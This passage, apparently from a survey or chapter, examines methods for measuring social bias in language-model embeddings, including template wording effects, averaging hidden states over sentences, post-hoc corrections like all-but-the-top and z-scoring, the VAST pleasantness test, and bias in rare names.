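Wording also matters in tests that don't use word vectors. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote templates from earlier bias studies by hand, changing the tense or punctuation or substituting a synonym, but keeping the content. For instance, "The situation makes *person* feel *emotion*" became "*Person* is feeling *emotion* due to the situation". Most of their templates are unbleached. They tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on four tasks.

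The task closest to SEAT uses the template "*Target* is *attribute*." The researchers compared the model's probabilities for male and female words in the first slot, correcting for its general preference for one gender. They then counted how many positive and negative traits were more strongly associated with male words.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
| --- | --- | --- |
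| "*Target* is *attribute*." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "*Target* was *attribute*." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "*Target* can be described as *attribute*." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Replacing *is* with *was* reverses the conclusion about which gender the model associates with most traits. This test compares probabilities, so cosine similarity can't be the cause of the reversal. May and colleagues' first explanation must therefore be at least partly right for some templates.

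In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the result of the significance test. Nine of the 13 made a significant difference in favour of men non-significant, and only one reversed the direction of the difference. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, switching from active to passive voice changed a gender gap from −0.114 to 0.175. Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates, or handwritten test sets where suitable ones exist.

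### What a null result means

May and colleagues stress that SEAT, like WEAT, can reveal a bias but can't rule one out. They warn against using the number of significant results, or their average size, as an overall measure of bias. They also reject the conclusion that BERT and ELMo are less biased than GloVe, even though their results suggest it at face value, because nobody trained these models to avoid bias and the training text came from ordinary human writing.

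The limitation matters most when researchers use SEAT to check whether they have removed a bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a version of BERT trained to be less biased, for which SEAT detected no significant bias on four of six test sets. The paper concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT and reports that it behaves erratically when the templates contain more context. The four null results alone don't support that conclusion, since successful debiasing and an insensitive test would both produce them.

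### Templates in recent work

Researchers still use templates to study hidden states. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* puts group words into fixed sentences such as "The *man* works as a *carpenter*." and trains classifiers to detect the group from the hidden states. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random sentence from one group above a random sentence from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Scores were about 1.0 on the template sentences but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, where most sentences mention no group. Templates can therefore make group information look much easier to detect than it is in ordinary text.

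Most tests of current chat models score answers to a prompt instead of comparing vectors. In these tests, wording usually changes the size of the bias more than its direction. *BiAxisBias* (2026) gave eight models the same task in five equivalent wordings. The bias score varied by 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B, the steadiest model, and by 14 for LLaMA-3 70B, but the ranking of the models was mostly stable. When the researchers compared three wordings at a time, the outcome changed for 10.5% of the items on average. It also changed for 6.3% when they sent an identical prompt three times, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording may be randomness in the answers.

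*BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test set for Bangladesh, found larger swings. On ambiguous questions in English, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. All the scores were positive, but in Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one wording and the most biased under another. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on different software for most of the later wordings, which may have contributed to the change in ranking. They advise comparing bias scores only under the same prompt.

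Rewording can also change whether a model answers at all. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of the people there. It also tested reworded questions on two closed models, in case their developers had trained them to look unbiased on the published wording. Neither model was less biased with that wording, but reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate on the intelligence question from 10% to 61% for places given as coordinates.

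## Does averaging a word over many real sentences solve the problem?

A template's bias score can depend on whether the tester wrote *is* or *was*. If the tester instead averages a word's hidden states over many real sentences, no single sentence has much influence. The resulting vectors do better than isolated-word vectors on most tests of meaning. But the average still depends on the text that supplied the sentences, and any stereotypes in that text can affect the score, which is a serious problem if the goal is to study the model rather than the text.

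### The procedure

Bommasani and colleagues turn a contextualised model into a table with one vector per word:

1. Choose a text collection and split it into sentences. They used English Wikipedia and dropped very short sentences and those of more than 75 tokens.
2. For each word, draw n random sentences that contain it.
3. Run the model on each sentence and keep the hidden states of the word's tokens at one layer.
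4. If the word has several tokens, merge their hidden states into one vector per sentence.
5. Merge the n sentence vectors into one.

For step 4 they tried the minimum, maximum and mean of each coordinate, as well as the last token's vector. For step 5 they tried the minimum, maximum and mean. The mean worked best in both steps.

They don't explain step 5, but a likely reason is that the maximum of a set of numbers tends to grow as the set gets larger. A word with 500 sentences would therefore get more extreme coordinates than a word with five, whatever the two words mean. The mean stabilises as the number of sentences grows.

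### More sentences, later layers

The table shows how well the averaged BERT-base vectors matched human similarity ratings. The number in brackets is the layer that did best.

| Sentences in total | RG65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.517 (1) | 0.683 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) |
| 100,000 | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| 500,000 | 0.726 (2) | 0.704 (1) | 0.512 (3) | 0.385 (4) |
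| 1,000,000 | 0.724 (1) | 0.705 (1) | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) |
| word2vec | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |

The sentence totals cover all 2,005 test words, so a million sentences is about 500 per word. The first tenfold increase in sentences raised the SimLex-999 score by 0.043, and the second raised it by only 0.013.

The best layer also tends to be a later one as the number of sentences grows. In the 24-layer BERT, the best layer for SimLex-999 was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. Picking the best layer for each test slightly overstates the method's performance, but with 500,000 sentences, layer 6 of that model beat word2vec and GloVe on all four tests.

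Bommasani and colleagues attribute the shift to variance. A word's hidden state in one sentence can be written as m + e, where m is its average over all possible sentences and e is the part specific to this sentence. If V is the average squared length of e, then:

expected squared error of an average over n independent sentences = V / n

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found that a word's hidden states differ more between sentences in the upper layers, so V is larger there relative to m. An average over only a few sentences therefore has enough error to hide whatever meaning those layers contain. As more sentences are added, most of the error averages out, and the upper layers match or outperform the earlier ones.

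The same reasoning exposes a risk for bias tests. The leftover error makes an averaged vector longer without, on average, changing its dot product with other words' vectors, so it lowers the cosine:

cos(average₁, average₂) ≈ cos(m₁, m₂) / √[(1 + r/n₁) × (1 + r/n₂)], where r = V / |m|²

Suppose r is 4 for every word, and *nurse* has a true cosine of 0.5 with both the male and the female words. If *nurse* and the male words have 500 sentences each but the female words have only five each, the measured cosines are about 0.50 and 0.37. *Nurse* then appears to lean male only because the female words are rarer in the collection. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this in their bias tests by using exactly 20 sentences for every word. They report fairly stable bias results with 20, 50 or 100 sentences per word.

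Their similarity tests, by contrast, drew sentences at random from the whole pool, so frequent words got many more sentences than rare ones. Words with no sentences kept their isolated-word vectors. Some of the early improvement in the similarity scores may therefore come from replacing those vectors rather than from reducing variance. GPT-2's results fit this explanation. Between 10,000 and 50,000 sentences, its SimLex-999 score rose from 0.261 to 0.438, while RoBERTa-base's rose only from 0.479 to 0.501. GPT-2's isolated-word vectors are nearly useless without a start token, so replacing them should improve its score more.

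### What averaging leaves in place

Bommasani and colleagues say it is unclear why reducing the variance helps, and suggest that averaging may counteract anisotropy. That seems unlikely, because any component shared by every hidden state is part of m, and averaging removes only e, the part that varies from sentence to sentence. If anything, averaged vectors should be closer together than single hidden states. The very high mean-cosine scores for GPT-2 in the same study's bias tables came from averaged vectors.

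Averaging also doesn't remove first-position states, because a decoder still computes one when the word opens a sentence without a start token. These states can be extremely long, so they can dominate the average. For example, the word might open one sentence in twenty and have a state of length 100 there, compared with length 1 in the others. That sentence would contribute a vector of length 5 to the average, and the other nineteen together would contribute less than 1. A tester could leave out those sentences, add a start token or scale every hidden state to length 1 before averaging. Bommasani and colleagues did not scale the vectors.

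### The 5% finding

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* is the usual source for the claim that one vector per word loses nearly everything. The study collected a word's hidden states from different sentences, stacked them as the rows of a matrix, and computed the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions:

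share explained by one direction = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Crowding raises this share for any set of vectors. Subtracting the share for randomly chosen occurrences of different words corrects for this and gives the study's figure of less than 5%. Without the subtraction, the share was still below 5% in BERT and ELMo but around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

Those figures don't fit the printed formula. If a word's hidden states have similar lengths, the share can't be smaller than their average cosine. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even different words have an average cosine of about 0.6, so the unadjusted share should be at least 60%. The actual calculation probably subtracted the average vector. If so, the 5% figure describes how much of the variation around the average lies along one direction, and doesn't measure how good the average is. This would explain why single vectors do so well on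 similarity tests despite such a low figure.

The study also found that words like *the*, *of* and *to* have some of the most variable hidden states, although they have few meanings. This variation seems to depend more on the variety of contexts a word appears in than on how many meanings it has, so giving each dictionary sense its own vector would remove only part of it.

### Merged meanings

An average over sentences still mixes a word's meanings in proportion to how often each one occurs. If a share p of the sentences use the first of two meanings:

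average = p × (mean for the first meaning) + (1 − p) × (mean for the second meaning)

*Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) argues that an average over suitably chosen sentences should lie very close to the word's predominant meaning. That works if the predominant meaning is the one the tester intends, but it may not be for some words in Bommasani and colleagues' lists. Their Asian surnames include *hong*, which in Wikipedia must occur mostly in *Hong Kong*, and their Christian words include *cross*, which is also a common verb. They used lower-case versions of BERT, so capital letters don't help to separate the uses. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) notes that averaging inherits this problem from static embeddings. It also tries clustering a word's hidden states, but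 the tester then has several vectors per word and must choose which to use in WEAT.

Recent work on static embeddings gives an idea of how much merging a word's vectors hurts performance. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained word2vec-style vectors on a November 2025 Wikipedia dump that had been automatically tagged for part of speech, so the verb *run* and the noun *run* got separate vectors. They then averaged each word's vectors, weighted by frequency, and tested the result. The scores below are for 300-dimensional vectors on SimVerb-3500, which tests verbs. The window is the number of neighbouring words on each side counted as context.

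| Vectors | Window of 1 | Window of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vector per word, trained without tags | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Separate vector for the verb | 0.371 | 0.305 |
| Separate vectors averaged together | 0.337 | 0.282 |

Averaging lost nearly all of the gain from separating words by part of speech. On MEN, a test with mixed parts of speech, the averaged vectors scored 0.014 to 0.020 below vectors trained without tags. Separation had helped nouns much less, so tests built on names and occupations may lose little. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are at greater risk because they include words like *love* and *abuse*, which can be nouns or verbs.

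Xue and colleagues also varied the text around each word. With 100 dimensions and a window of 1, vectors trained on verbs alone scored 0.289 on SimVerb-3500. Putting the adverbs back raised the score to 0.327, but adding the same number of random words from the same lines gave 0.288. The kind of context can therefore matter more than the amount. These results are for static embeddings, so the sizes of the effects may differ in BERT or Qwen3.

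### How many sentences are enough?

Gupta and Jaggi extended the experiment to a Wikipedia collection of 54 million sentences and found that the quality of the averaged vectors levels off. The best BERT-base layer reached 0.522 on SimLex-999, compared with the 0.513 that Bommasani and colleagues got from a million sentences. Processing the 2,005 words took about three days on one graphics processor for 12-layer models and five days for 24-layer ones.

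Most users need far fewer sentences. Vulić and colleagues found that using 100 sentences per word was consistently but only marginally better than using ten. Tikhomirova and Wulff settled on 50 because pilot runs showed diminishing returns beyond that. In their ten models, averaged vectors beat template vectors, but they doubt that the gain justifies running the model 50 times per word instead of once.

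Averaging takes little computation for a WEAT because the word lists are short. Four lists of eight words, with 20 sentences per word, come to 640 sentences, which is a small job for BERT even on a laptop. The amount of computation that *One Word Is Not Enough* and others object to is mainly a problem for whole vocabularies.

Rare words are harder because the collection may not contain enough sentences that use them. Gupta and Jaggi tested vectors on 2,034 pairs of rare words. BERT-base's averaged vectors scored 0.458 at their best layer, below the 0.485 of word2vec-style vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text. Gupta and Jaggi's own method, which trains a new static vector for each word to match the average of BERT's hidden states for the sentences containing it, scored 0.547. Training took 15 to 18 hours for a 12-layer model and covered up to 750,000 words. These vectors are less suitable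 for auditing BERT, though, because they come from extra training and are not BERT's own hidden states for the word.

Many names are rare, and a tester who can't find 20 sentences containing a given name has to drop it, average fewer sentences or use an isolated-word vector. If this happens more often with one group's names, the bias score may partly measure the shortage of text about that group.

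### Whose associations does the average contain?

A context-averaged vector depends on both the model and the sentences. The sentences can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's hidden states for *nurse* lean towards the female words by 6 units when the sentence contains *she*, lean towards the male words by 4 units when it contains *he*, and lean female by 1 unit otherwise. The lean of the average is the average of the leans:

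| Text collection | Sentences with *she* | Sentences with *he* | Sentences with neither | Average lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.5 towards female |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 towards male |

(Cosine then divides by the length of the averaged vector, which changes the size of the lean but not its direction.) The two rows use the same model and differ only in the text. In practice the attribute words' vectors would change too, because they are also averages over the collection. Drawing more sentences doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for that collection more precise. Bommasani and colleagues found stability between 20 and 100 sentences, but all their sentences came from Wikipedia, so they didn't test whether a different collection would change the result.

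This dependence is useful for auditing a text collection. A researcher comparing two newspapers can keep the model fixed, average over each newspaper's sentences and attribute the difference in scores to the text. Spliethöver and colleagues used averaging for a similar purpose in their study of news articles. The difference between two collections is easier to interpret than either score alone, because each score also reflects the model's own associations.

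This dependence on the choice of text is a confound when auditing a model. Using the same sentences for every model helps, but doesn't make the comparison completely fair. In "the nurse checked his blood pressure", BERT's hidden state for *nurse* can draw on *his*, but GPT-2's can't, because it is computed only from *nurse* and the words before it. Bommasani and colleagues drew all their sentences from Wikipedia, so if both models score high, the reason may be that Wikipedia describes men and women differently. They leave the choice of text to future work and suggest that sentences from the field where the model will be used might give better vectors for that field.

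One way to estimate how much the sentences contribute is to hide the word. In *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) replaced each occurrence of a noun with BERT's mask token and averaged the hidden states at that position, using up to 500 Wikipedia sentences per noun. The resulting vector depends only on the rest of each sentence. They then trained classifiers to sort nouns into 25 broad categories such as *person*, *animal* and *plant*. Using the last layer of BERT-large, the classifiers scored 66.5 out of 100 with the word hidden and 45.6 with it visible. On SimLex-999, a word-similarity benchmark, hiding the word lowered the score from 0.587 to 0.410. Masked vectors seem better for identifying what kind of thing a word refers to than for telling similar words apart.

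Li and colleagues didn't measure social bias, but a tester could run WEAT on both kinds of vector. If *nurse* leans just as strongly towards the female words when it is hidden, the word itself may add little to the measured association. This comparison wouldn't completely separate the text's influence from the model's. A sentence about a hospital ward that mentions no one's gender might still produce a female-leaning vector because the model associates hospitals with women.

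A more direct control is to put *nurse* and *engineer* into the same real sentences, so that any difference between their vectors must come from the words. This produces some odd text, such as an engineer taking a patient's blood pressure, and so partly brings back the unnatural-input problem. Another option is to swap *he* and *she* throughout the sentences and average over both versions. This balances the pronouns but leaves other differences in the text, such as topic.

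Selecting only typical sentences could skew a bias test. Li and colleagues discarded a masked vector if its nearest neighbours all came from the same noun, reasoning that such a sentence expresses something peculiar to that noun. One example mentions the "banana equivalent dose", a measure of radiation, which reveals little about bananas in general. The filter improved their classifiers, usually by a few points or less. In a bias test, however, such a filter might remove the sentences that go against a stereotype, or the ones that express it most strongly, and the tester would have to check to know which.

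### Is the average a faithful proxy for the model?

Bommasani and colleagues write that it is unclear what information is lost when hidden states become a single vector, and that whether it is valid to treat that vector as a reliable proxy "still remains open".

Their own results give some reason to doubt that averaging solves the problem. RoBERTa was designed as an improvement on BERT, but its averaged vectors weren't reliably better. With 100,000 sentences, vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT-base, did better than BERT-base's on three of the four similarity tests. If better models don't reliably produce better averaged vectors, we have little reason to assume that the vectors' bias scores reflect the models' biases.

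This matters less when the vectors are meant to replace the model, because they then only have to work well. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, extracted static vectors from a model built to represent whole sentences, because averaging stored word vectors takes far less computation than running the model. According to *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact encoder for Russian sentences, Wada and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over many occurrences in a text collection. They then removed components that didn't help represent sentences.

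An audit also needs the averaged vectors to be faithful to the model. BERT never computes the average vector for *nurse* or uses it to make a prediction. It works with the hidden states from one text at a time. The average could be close to neutral even if the model treats nurses as female in some contexts and male in others.

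## Can the distortion be removed after the vectors are extracted?

Averaging over sentences can't remove what all the hidden states share, including the dominant dimensions that determine most cosine similarities in the later layers of GPT-2 and BERT. But a tester can also correct the vectors arithmetically after the model produces them. In GPT-2's last layer, the uncorrected vectors barely reflect how pleasant a word is, while the corrected ones match human ratings of pleasantness well. Some bias scores, however, change with the correction's settings.

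### Testing vectors for pleasantness

To judge a correction, a tester needs a measure of vector quality that doesn't depend on the bias under study. Wolfe and Caliskan built their Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST) around valence, or pleasantness, because people largely agree on it and psychologists have collected ratings for thousands of words. The test has four steps:

1. Put each rated word into a sentence.
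2. Take the word's hidden state at every layer.
3. At each layer, compute the word's single-category WEAT score, with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words as the attribute sets.
4. Correlate the scores with the human ratings. The correlation is the layer's VAST score.

Wolfe and Caliskan used three sets of ratings, covering 399, 1,034 and 13,915 words. The smallest is the easiest because it contains mostly very pleasant and very unpleasant words. The GPT-2 figures below are for that set, except in the comparison of whole and split words.

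They also varied the sentences, to find out whether a vector reflects the word or its surroundings:

- random: a sentence from Reddit that contains the word
- bleached: "This is *word*"
- aligned: a sentence that matches the word's rating, such as "It is very pleasant to think of *word*" for a word like *love*
- misaligned: a sentence that clashes with the rating, so that *love* gets "It is very unpleasant to think of *word*"

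If a vector reflected only the word, all four settings would give the same score. In layer 8 of GPT-2, the random, bleached and misaligned scores were within 0.01 of one another on all three sets of ratings. By layer 11 they had diverged to 0.72 for random sentences, 0.76 for bleached and 0.55 for misaligned, while aligned sentences scored 0.77. A context-averaged vector from layer 11 would therefore partly reflect how pleasant the sentences are.

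Layer 8 looks like the best choice for a WEAT on GPT-2, but this doesn't hold for other models. In XLNet the settings agreed most closely at layer 4, and in RoBERTa they differed from the first layer onward.

### Whole words and split words

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 8,421 of the 13,915 words whole and splits the other 5,494. Wolfe and Caliskan compared the split words with an equal number of randomly chosen whole ones, all in Reddit sentences. They used only whole words as attributes, so that poor attribute vectors couldn't explain the result.

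Whole words scored 0.70 at layer 0, the embedding stage, while split words peaked at only 0.46, at layer 8. XLNet showed the same pattern, with whole words scoring 0.72 at layer 0 and split words peaking at 0.45 at layer 5. A word list that contains both kinds therefore mixes good vectors with poor ones, especially in the early layers.

The lower correlation for split words may be due to their rarity rather than the splitting. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, and Wolfe and Caliskan didn't control for frequency. GPT-2 may represent these words poorly because they appeared less often in its training text. People may also agree less about how pleasant an unfamiliar word is, which would lower the correlation for any set of vectors.

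### Removing the largest components

In GPT-2's last layer, VAST scores fell in every setting, even when the sentence matched the word. Wolfe and Caliskan traced this to eight coordinates that make up more than 80% of a vector's length. To remove their influence they used a method called all-but-the-top, which other researchers had devised for static embeddings:

1. Average all the vectors to get μ, and subtract μ from each one.
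2. Find the principal components of the results. The first component, u₁, is the direction in which the vectors vary most. The second, u₂, is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to u₁, and so on. Each has length 1.
3. Subtract each vector's part along the first D components:

corrected v = (v − μ) − [(v − μ) · u₁] u₁ − … − [(v − μ) · u_D] u_D

An invented example with three-dimensional vectors shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose *joy* is (1, 0, 14), *grief* is (−1, 0, 14), *nurse* is (0, 1, 6) and *engineer* is (0, −1, 6). The third coordinate is large and varies for reasons unrelated to meaning. The mean is (0, 0, 10), and the first principal component lies along the third coordinate.

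| Pair | Original cosine | Mean subtracted | First component also removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *joy* and *grief* | 0.990 | 0.882 | −1 |
| *joy* and *nurse* | 0.984 | −0.941 | 0 |
| *nurse* and *engineer* | 0.946 | 0.882 | −1 |

Subtracting the mean leaves *joy* and *grief* looking like near-synonyms, because both still have an unusually high third coordinate. Removing the component makes them look like opposites.

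*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021) prints the formula with a small error, putting the original v inside the square brackets instead of v − μ. Using this version would leave all four words with a third coordinate of −10 and crowd them together again.

Wolfe and Caliskan removed eight components from GPT-2's last layer, with these effects on the VAST score:

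| | Random | Bleached | Aligned | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| After | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

The last layer evidently still encoded how pleasant the words were, but the large components had masked this in the cosine similarities. The aligned and misaligned scores remain far apart after the correction, so the sentence still influences them.

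Removing two components improved even GPT-2's layer 8, which then scored 0.87 on VAST with bleached sentences and 0.90 with aligned ones, about as well as the best static embeddings (0.88). The bleached layer-8 vectors also reached 0.50 on SimLex-999 and 0.66 on WordSim-353, above GPT-2's previous bests of 0.45 and 0.64. In XLNet's last layer, removing one component raised the VAST score from 0.56 to 0.74, and removing five raised it to 0.76.

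The large components that are removed seem to contain information about grammar and the next word. Wolfe and Caliskan trained classifiers to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable from the vector of its last word. Classifiers using only eleven components did as well as those using the complete 768-number vector, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.65 for both. Other classifiers predicted whether the next word was a noun. They scored 0.62 using eight components of the current word's vector and 0.59 using the vector without those eight.

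This seems to conflict slightly with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that zeroing the dominant coordinates hardly changes GPT-2's predictions. Both results can be true if the rest of the vector contains enough of the same information. Losing some grammatical information probably does little harm to a WEAT and may even help, because the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words mix nouns, verbs and adjectives.

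### Bias scores after the correction

Wolfe and Caliskan then ran the ten standard WEATs on GPT-2's last layer, with each word in a bleached sentence. After they removed eight components, eight of the ten tests showed more stereotype-congruent associations than before. They concluded that the large components mask social bias as well as meaning.

One would expect an increase if the dominant dimensions vary from word to word in ways unrelated to the stereotype, because such variation pulls the effect size towards zero.

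Eight out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the correction were equally likely to raise or lower each score, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time. That calculation assumes the ten tests are independent, but three concern racial bias and three concern gender. Two others don't measure social bias, since one compares flowers with insects and the other compares musical instruments with weapons.

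The rise in the VAST score is better evidence that the correction works, because ratings of how pleasant *diamond* or *poison* is don't depend on anyone's views about social groups. This evidence mainly supports the WEATs that use pleasant and unpleasant words. Eight may not be the right number of components for a test that compares career words with family words.

Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that some effect sizes, especially for names, vary with the number of components removed. They tried removing 0 to 12 components. GPT-2 also has 13 sets of hidden states, and there are at least four ways to merge the pieces of a split word, so each WEAT has at least 676 possible versions (13 × 13 × 4) even if the sentence stays the same. Many would give similar results, but an analyst who wanted a large effect, or none, could choose among them.

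A common rule of thumb is to remove one component for every hundred coordinates, which gives seven for every layer of GPT-2. Wolfe and Caliskan instead removed eight in the last layer and two in layer 8. A safer procedure would be to choose the number that gives the best VAST score before running any bias test, then also report the effect sizes for neighbouring numbers, so that readers can see whether the sign changes between, for example, seven and eight components.

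The analyst also has to decide which vectors to compute the mean and the components from. Four WEAT lists of eight words provide only 32 vectors, which vary in at most 31 directions after centring. Removing eight components would discard about a quarter of those directions, and the one with the most variance might well be the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words that the test relies on. Components computed from a large, varied vocabulary are less likely to capture that difference.

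### Mean-centring, z-scores and ranks

Simpler corrections leave fewer choices. The simplest is mean-centring, which is just the first step of all-but-the-top. Another is to turn each coordinate into a z-score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (vᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Converting the coordinates to z-scores makes them all vary by the same amount, so the dominant dimensions affect the cosine only as much as any other. In the three-coordinate example, that is still too much, because every pair of words gets a cosine of −0.33. One unwanted coordinate should matter less in GPT-2, where it would be one of 768.

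A third option is to replace each number in a vector with its rank within that vector. This limits the influence of extreme values without requiring a mean or standard deviation from other words.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared these corrections on four word-similarity tests, using vectors averaged over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Z-scores did best overall and helped in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Mean-centring helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary so much that the centred cosines still depend on them. Using ranks improved results in every layer of all four models, though often by less than z-scores or all-but-the-top did. After correction, the later layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones. Much of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers therefore comes from using cosine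 on uncorrected vectors.

Sajjad and colleagues found that z-scores lowered performance on tests of similarity and analogy in the last two layers of RoBERTa. The coordinates in those layers vary very little, so dividing by their standard deviations may have amplified noise. Combining all-but-the-top with z-scores worked best on these tests, particularly in the higher layers. The researchers also tried scaling every hidden state to length 1 before averaging, but the results for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet stayed the same to two decimal places.

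The studies report conflicting results for all-but-the-top in the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it didn't significantly improve GPT-2's similarity scores there, however many components they removed, and Sajjad and colleagues found that it wasn't very effective in the top two layers of XLNet. Wolfe and Caliskan reported large gains in the last layers of both models.

The difference may come from the tests, since Wolfe and Caliskan measured pleasantness and the others measured mainly similarity. The sentences may also matter, since the bleached setting put every word at the end of the same short sentence, which held position and punctuation constant, while the other two studies used varied Wikipedia text. The shared sentence can't be the whole explanation, because Wolfe and Caliskan's GPT-2 score also rose from 0.17 to 0.58 when each word had a different Reddit sentence.

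All of these experiments corrected vectors for words in sentences, so they don't show whether the same arithmetic would fix isolated-word vectors. It could help if the first-position state in GPT-2 still contains the word's meaning along with the shared component, but it can't restore information the hidden state lacks.

### Rare names

Subtracting the same mean and components from every vector is a problem if the distortion differs between groups of words. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, looked for such differences in 3,757 American first names, which they labelled by the gender and racial group that most often uses them. They counted how often each name occurs in the training text of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, or in the nearest available copy. In Wikipedia, names most often used by white men occurred a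 median of 28,455 times, compared with 1,566 for names most often used by Black women.

The tokenizers also treated the groups differently. The table shows the share of names that each one kept whole.

| Names | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men's | 61.9% | 53.5% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| White women's | 30.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| Black men's | 56.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 53.1% |
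| Black women's | 8.1% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 16.2% |

(The GPT-2 figure for Black women's names may be a misprint, because Wolfe and Caliskan write that every model keeps white men's names whole most often.)

They then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name *Taylor*, replaced it with each of the other names, and measured how similar each name's hidden states were across sentences. The hidden states of rarer names changed less, with correlations between frequency and similarity ranging from −0.52 to −0.76 across the models and layers tested. Since every name appeared in the same sentences, the sentences can't explain the difference between names.

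Splitting names into pieces could account for part of it. The second piece of a split name always follows the same first piece, so part of its context is the same in every sentence. That alone would make its hidden states more alike across sentences.

Wolfe and Caliskan interpreted the pattern as overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few training contexts they appeared in. Part of their evidence was an apparent correlation between a name's rarity and how far its vector moved from its starting value as it passed through the layers, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reports that a bug had transposed the data and that the correlation wasn't significant after correction. The erratum doesn't affect the results on splitting or on similarity between sentences.

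The link between rarity and bias scores is much less consistent. Among names from minority racial groups in BERT, rarer names leaned more towards unpleasant words when the test used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. With eight words in each list, the correlation was −0.02. In the other three models, the six correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.23. The study is good evidence that names from different groups get systematically different vectors, but it doesn't show that rarity shifts bias scores in one direction.

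A correction computed over all words would remove a difference between groups only if that difference happened to lie along one of the removed components. This may be why the effect sizes for names in the VAST study depend so much on how many components are removed.

Splitting a name into several tokens may affect its vector more than it affects the model's behaviour. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked current models to choose between pairs of names. The order of the two names mattered most, with models between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the first. The models also consistently preferred more stereotypically white names, but the number of tokens in a name didn't seem to affect the choice. If this last result holds more widely, a WEAT on names could pick up a tokenizer effect that has little influence on the model's decisions.

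### Measuring along a learned direction

Instead of altering the vectors, a tester can measure them differently. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of 25 pleasant words from those of 25 unpleasant ones. The classifier finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sets, and the direction u at right angles to that boundary serves as a scale of pleasantness. A vector's position on the scale is its projection:

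S(v, u) = (v · u) / (u · u)

In the example with *joy* and *grief*, the classifier would find the direction (1, 0, 0). *Joy* then scores 1, *grief* scores −1, and *nurse* and *engineer* both score 0, however large the third coordinate is. The tester doesn't have to decide how many components to remove, but the choice of training words now matters more.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues checked the method by correlating projections with human ratings of 399 words, and compared it with the usual cosine-based score:

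| Model | Best layer, cosine | Best layer, projection | Last layer, cosine | Last layer, projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| ALBERT | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| XLNet | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Projection helps most in the last layer, where dominant dimensions distort cosine similarity the most. Its advantage shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.08 if testers can pick the best layer.

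The classifier's training inputs were isolated words, each preceded only by a start token. The high correlations suggest that this input is good enough to find a pleasantness direction, at least when the words are as extreme as *paradise* and *murder*.

For the bias test, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the word *person* instead of the words for social groups. They put it at the end of phrases such as "a young thin … female person", which use one description from each of twelve pairs, and generated all 4,096 combinations. Because *person* comes last, even a decoder can use every description. To compare *affluent* with *destitute*, they averaged the projection of *person* over the 2,048 phrases containing each word, then divided the difference between the two means by the standard deviation over all the phrases.

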